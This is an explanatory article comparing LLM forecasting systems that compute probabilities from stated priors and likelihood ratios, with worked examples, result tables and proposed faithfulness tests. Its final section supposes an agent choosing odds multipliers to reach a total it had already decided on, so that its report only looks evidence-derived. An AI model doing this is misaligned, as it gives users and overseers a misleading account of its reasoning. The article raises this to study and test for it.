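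A developer can close the gap between a model's stated weights and its estimate by having the model judge each item and computing the estimate from those judgments with a fixed formula. Suppose a model puts a candidate's chance of winning at 30% before seeing any evidence. It gives likelihood ratios of 2 for a poll, 1.5 for an endorsement and 0.8 for a scandal. The ratios multiply to 2.4, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.03 and the probability from 30% to 50.7%. Without the poll, the ratios multiply to 1.2 and the estimate is 34.0%, so the poll's leave-one-out contribution is 16.7 percentage points.

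| Item | Likelihood ratio | Log of the ratio | Estimate without the item | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | 2 | 0.69 | 34.0% | +16.7 |
| Endorsement | 1.5 | 0.41 | 40.7% | +10.0 |
| Scandal | 0.8 | −0.22 | 56.2% | −5.5 |

The logs add up exactly to the change in log odds. The leave-one-out effects sum to 21.2 points, slightly more than the 20.7-point rise in the estimate, because the same change in log odds moves the estimate by a different number of points depending on where it starts. All these figures come from simple arithmetic and don't require rerunning the model.

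### LEAP: one item per call

LEAP, the forecasting system of Chen and colleagues, takes over after an agent has searched the web and collected evidence. It works in six steps:

1. **Prior.** If the target has a reliable numerical history, such as a share price, code calculates the prior from that. Otherwise the model usually states a prior in a call that contains the question but no evidence.
2. **Items.** The model reads each item in a separate call, without the other items or a running total. It gives no forecast and only labels how the item bears on each possible answer.
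3. **Conversion.** A fixed table turns the labels into numbers. Where several answers can be true at once, strong support means that the item has a probability of 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.15 if it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. LEAP repeats each call ten times and shrinks the ratio towards 1 if the labels disagree.
4. **Duplicates.** The model also names the source behind each item, and the program keeps one item per source. On average this left 4.4 of 5.1 items.
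5. **Update.** The program adds the logs of the ratios to the log odds of the prior, as in the example. It first multiplies each log by a weight for the type of evidence and by a tempering factor. A factor below 1 weakens every item, which helps if the items overlap. LEAP's default is 1, which changes nothing.
6. **Contributions.** The program repeats the update without each item and reports the difference.

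For numerical targets such as a price, the prior and the items are bell curves, and the update averages them, weighting each by its precision. In one multiple-choice case, LEAP gave Georgia, the eventual winner, an 80% chance of winning a rugby championship, with 36 percentage points coming from the official tournament page. When the same model read all the evidence at once, it gave Portugal the highest probability, at 33%.

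Across 347 questions, LEAP answered more accurately than direct prompting on the same evidence for all five models tested, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Its Brier scores were better for three models and about the same for two. Only 157 of the questions were forecasts, and the rest asked for existing facts. Chen and colleagues looked more closely at 60 questions with GPT-5.4-mini. Calibration error here is the typical gap between a model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer is right.

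| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.269 | 18.4 points |
| Direct prompting with LEAP's prior, two answers averaged | 0.250 | 14.7 points |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 21.3 points |
| LEAP without duplicate removal | 0.230 | 15.8 points |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 8.8 points |

The second row uses about as much computation as LEAP, so extra computation and the prior don't explain the whole gain. But the prior is essential, because without it LEAP did worse than direct prompting.

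Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the weights were the right size. Halving the log of every ratio worsened the Brier score only from 0.206 to 0.217. Doubling the logs, which turns a ratio of 5.7 into one of 32, worsened it only to 0.214. With 60 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### AuditForecast: a base probability and odds multipliers

Cao and colleagues' AuditForecast system uses a single agent for the whole forecast. The agent first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question, retrieves the inputs and calculates a base probability with code. It then searches for factors the base leaves out. It must explain why the base doesn't already include each one, and it merges factors that share a cause. Finally, it gives each factor an odds multiplier and updates the base using the product of the multipliers.

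One question asked whether Apple's shares would close above $300 that day. The agent started from an overnight price of $296.71 and a typical daily movement of 1.53%. Assuming no upward or downward drift, that gave a base probability of 23.6%. It listed three factors:

| Factor | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Falling stock index futures | 0.85 |
| Repeated failures to stay above $300 | 0.78 |
| Strong earnings and a share buyback | 1.12 |

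The multipliers lower the probability to 18.6%. Three research agents that weighed the evidence in prose gave 43%, 45% and 75%. The shares closed below $300.

Cao and colleagues tested the system on live questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The comparison agent searched the web and then wrote a probability. These are the Brier scores for two of the three models:

| Model and market | Comparison agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
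|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |

They claim better calibration too, but they give only Brier scores, which also reward telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Most of the accuracy seems to come from the base. On 369 questions about whether a price would cross a threshold, the base alone scored 0.098, and adding the multipliers improved the score to 0.094. In a test on 37 events, the formula scored 0.076, and the agent scored 0.082 when it combined the same kind of factors in prose. This second comparison matters most here, but 37 events are too few to settle it.

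Cao and colleagues also let agents list evidence with weights and combine the weights however they liked. The agents almost always started at 50% and added or subtracted points, as in "Final = 0.50 - 0.13 = 0.37". The sum is explicit, but nothing justifies the 50%. These forecasts were less accurate than AuditForecast's on both markets.

### When the model's own number is better

Murphy (2026) got the opposite result in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. The paper's agent searches in steps and keeps a structured summary with a probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. The model writes each new probability itself. The summary lists evidence without weights, so it isn't guaranteed to show what moved the number.

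Murphy replayed the evidence from 80 questions through Bayes' rule. For each batch of search results, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate call it rated the same text on the assumption that the event would not happen. The formula for the log likelihood ratio was

ln[(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

Ratings of 8 and 3 therefore give a ratio of 2.4. Murphy also tried asking for the log ratio directly, but the answers were inflated, often had the wrong sign, and gave uniformly worse forecasts. AuditForecast could have the same problems because it asks its agent for multipliers directly, though the agent gives them after a long analysis and usually keeps them close to 1.

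The Brier Index in the table is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

| Method | Brier Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability only | 63.1 | 11.7 points |
| Bayes' rule, each batch judged without earlier evidence | 63.1 | 11.2 points |
| Bayes' rule, best version | 65.7 | 10.3 points |
| Model writes the probability | 70.4 | 8.3 points |

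The best version used short summaries of the search results and showed the model the earlier evidence. It also used a tempering factor of 0.35, which makes a ratio of 2 count as only 1.27, so an accurate account would have to list 1.27. Murphy chose that factor using the same 80 questions used to test the formula, which should have improved the formula's score, but it still lost the comparison.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. LEAP was compared with a model that read everything once, while Murphy's formula was compared with an agent that revised its estimate after each search. Murphy's formula also started from 50% when there was no market price, and LEAP did badly without a good prior. Murphy's main agent runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the replayed forecasts came from that agent, the model that wrote the probabilities was stronger than the one that rated the evidence.

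Formulas lose information when pieces of evidence work in combination. In the earlier example, a leaked memo discusses a merger under a code name, and an article explains the name. A model that reads them in separate calls should give each a ratio of about 1, so the forecast doesn't change, even though a model that reads both would learn about the merger. Showing the model the earlier evidence solves this, but deleting the memo then changes the article's ratio too.

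Murphy describes another change that a list of items can't capture, because no single search result accounts for it. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. In one run the agent stayed at 65% through seven steps, then submitted 28% without finding anything new. It had combined two things it already knew, which together suggested that the site used static maps that someone would have to edit by hand. The site did not display the name by that date.

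### What the formula guarantees

Computing a forecast from the listed prior and weights guarantees that they produce the final number, so the Bayes check can't fail. Removing an entry from the calculation changes the result by exactly the reported contribution. Shen's statistical model of clinical trials had the same property because its prediction combined named contributions.

Removing an article from the system's input is a different test. In LEAP, the prior and the other ratios come from calls that never included the article, so they should stay the same apart from sampling noise, unless the article has a duplicate. If articles A and B report the same news and LEAP keeps only A, it calculates A's contribution with B still excluded, so the contribution measures the effect of losing the news altogether. But if the newspaper retracts A and the client reruns LEAP without it, LEAP will keep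 B instead and the forecast may hardly move.

AuditForecast offers much less protection and guarantees only the arithmetic, because one agent reads everything before it writes the base and the multipliers. Without a given article, the agent might choose other factors, change the remaining multipliers or run different searches.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent given the outcome. For events where their independence check had merged factors, Cao and colleagues found that removing the check raised the average number of factors the agent listed from 1.1 to 2.6 and worsened the Brier score from 0.088 to 0.104. Two stronger models looked for double counting and found it at rates of 5.8% and 8.7% with the check and 12.7% without it, so the check reduces double counting but misses some cases.

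The list can also repeat evidence that the base already includes. The Apple forecast applied a multiplier of 1.12 for earnings published nearly three weeks earlier. The agent argued that the base left out the earnings because it assumed no drift, but the base started from a share price that already reflected them.

LEAP has a similar problem in a published example that forecasts the highest price Apple's shares would reach on a given day. Code calculated the prior from the last seven daily highs, and the first item of evidence was the previous day's high, which was almost certainly one of those seven. Counting it again moved the forecast by only 15 cents but narrowed the standard deviation from about $6.40 to $5.70. Direct prompting gave a forecast of $249.00, which was closer to the actual high of $249.41 than LEAP's final forecast of $250.16.

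Contributions that add up exactly can still mislead about removal. Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan (2026), in *FACTS-MAS*, forecast the number of homes for sale in US cities by combining separate forecasts based on recent trends, the season, the economy and other evidence. Most of these come from ordinary statistical models. Each forecast gets a weight based on its past accuracy, and its contribution is

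weight × (its forecast − the last observed value)

These contributions sum to the forecast change. Suppose a city has 1,000 homes for sale. The trend forecast is 1,100 with a weight of 0.6, and the seasonal forecast is 1,050 with a weight of 0.4. The contributions are +60 and +20, so the combined forecast is 1,080. If someone removes the trend forecast, the seasonal forecast gets all the weight and the combined forecast falls by 30 homes to 1,050. That drop is half of the trend's listed contribution.

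Karthikeyan and colleagues warn that the weights are not estimates of causal effects. A source can get a low weight because it repeats another source, because its model extracts the information badly, or because it has little predictive value. Similarly, a likelihood ratio near 1 may mean that the article is uninformative or that the model misread it.

### Testing a ratio by editing its item

When a formula computes the forecast from the model's stated ratios, the account describes the calculation accurately even if the ratios are arbitrary. For example, the model could give a ratio of 2 to every article that mentions the candidate, whatever the article reports. To find out whether a ratio depends on what an item reports, the tester has to edit the item and see whether the ratio changes.

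| Edit | Ratio to expect if the model uses the content |
|---|---|
| Reword the article | about the same |
| Reverse the main fact | on the other side of 1 |
| Substitute an irrelevant article of the same length | close to 1 |
| Change "may approve" to "has approved" | further from 1 |

Reversing a fact doesn't necessarily turn a ratio of 3 into 1/3, as with chest pain. The tester should repeat each call and compare the logs of the ratios, using the reworded articles as the control. LEAP's fixed labels will hide small changes.

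The test takes little compute in LEAP because the tester only has to rerun the call for the edited item. In AuditForecast, the tester would save the pages that the agent retrieved, edit one, and rerun the whole forecast from the saved pages. The multiplier for the factor that the edited page informs should change, while the base and the multipliers for unrelated factors should not.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report such a test. Cao and colleagues checked whether multipliers were stable when the same factor appeared in several runs with different wording. For GPT-5.4, the direction was consistent for 86% of these factors, and the log of the multiplier had a standard deviation of 0.074. That is small relative to a multiplier of 0.78, whose log is −0.25, but less so relative to one of 1.12, whose log is 0.11. A multiplier could also be stable because the model always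 responds to a topic the same way, regardless of the article's content.

Checking forecasts against outcomes tests their accuracy, so it can't replace these edits. With hindsight, an AI judge rated 66% of AuditForecast's multipliers on stock questions reasonable in size, and far more of the rest overstated than understated. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found only a weak relationship between whether a model's answer was correct and whether the model reported its factors faithfully.

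The separate sessions described earlier for the Bayes check would also show whether each stated ratio matches how far its item moves the model's own estimate. A mismatch wouldn't make the account of the computed forecast unfaithful, because the formula uses the stated ratios.

### Ratios chosen to reach a total

An agent that has already formed an overall view can choose multipliers to match it. If the AuditForecast agent had already settled on 19% for Apple, it could have started from the base of 23.6% and picked any three multipliers whose product is about 0.76. The report would look the same as one that derived the estimate from the evidence. Nobody has shown that AuditForecast's agents do this, but the experiments by Cox and colleagues make it a realistic worry.

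The tester could test this by supplying a higher figure for the daily movement of Apple's shares, to raise the base to 30%, while keeping the news the same. If the agent judges each factor by its evidence, the product of the multipliers should stay at about 0.74, and the forecast should rise to 24%. If the agent is aiming for 19%, the product will fall to about 0.55.

LEAP's separate calls make this kind of targeting much harder, because no call shows the model what the other items contribute. But each call still includes the question, and the model may already favour an answer because of its training. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's response to new evidence into two parts, one from the evidence itself and one that depends on how strongly the model already favoured the answer. Under Bayes' rule the second part should be zero, since the prior already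 accounts for that preference.

Even a slight leak of this kind compounds across articles. If the model's opinion multiplies every ratio by 1.2, five irrelevant articles will raise a forecast from 30% to 52%. The tester can look for the leak by giving LEAP irrelevant articles on many questions and checking whether the ratios tend to favour the answer the model gives with no evidence.
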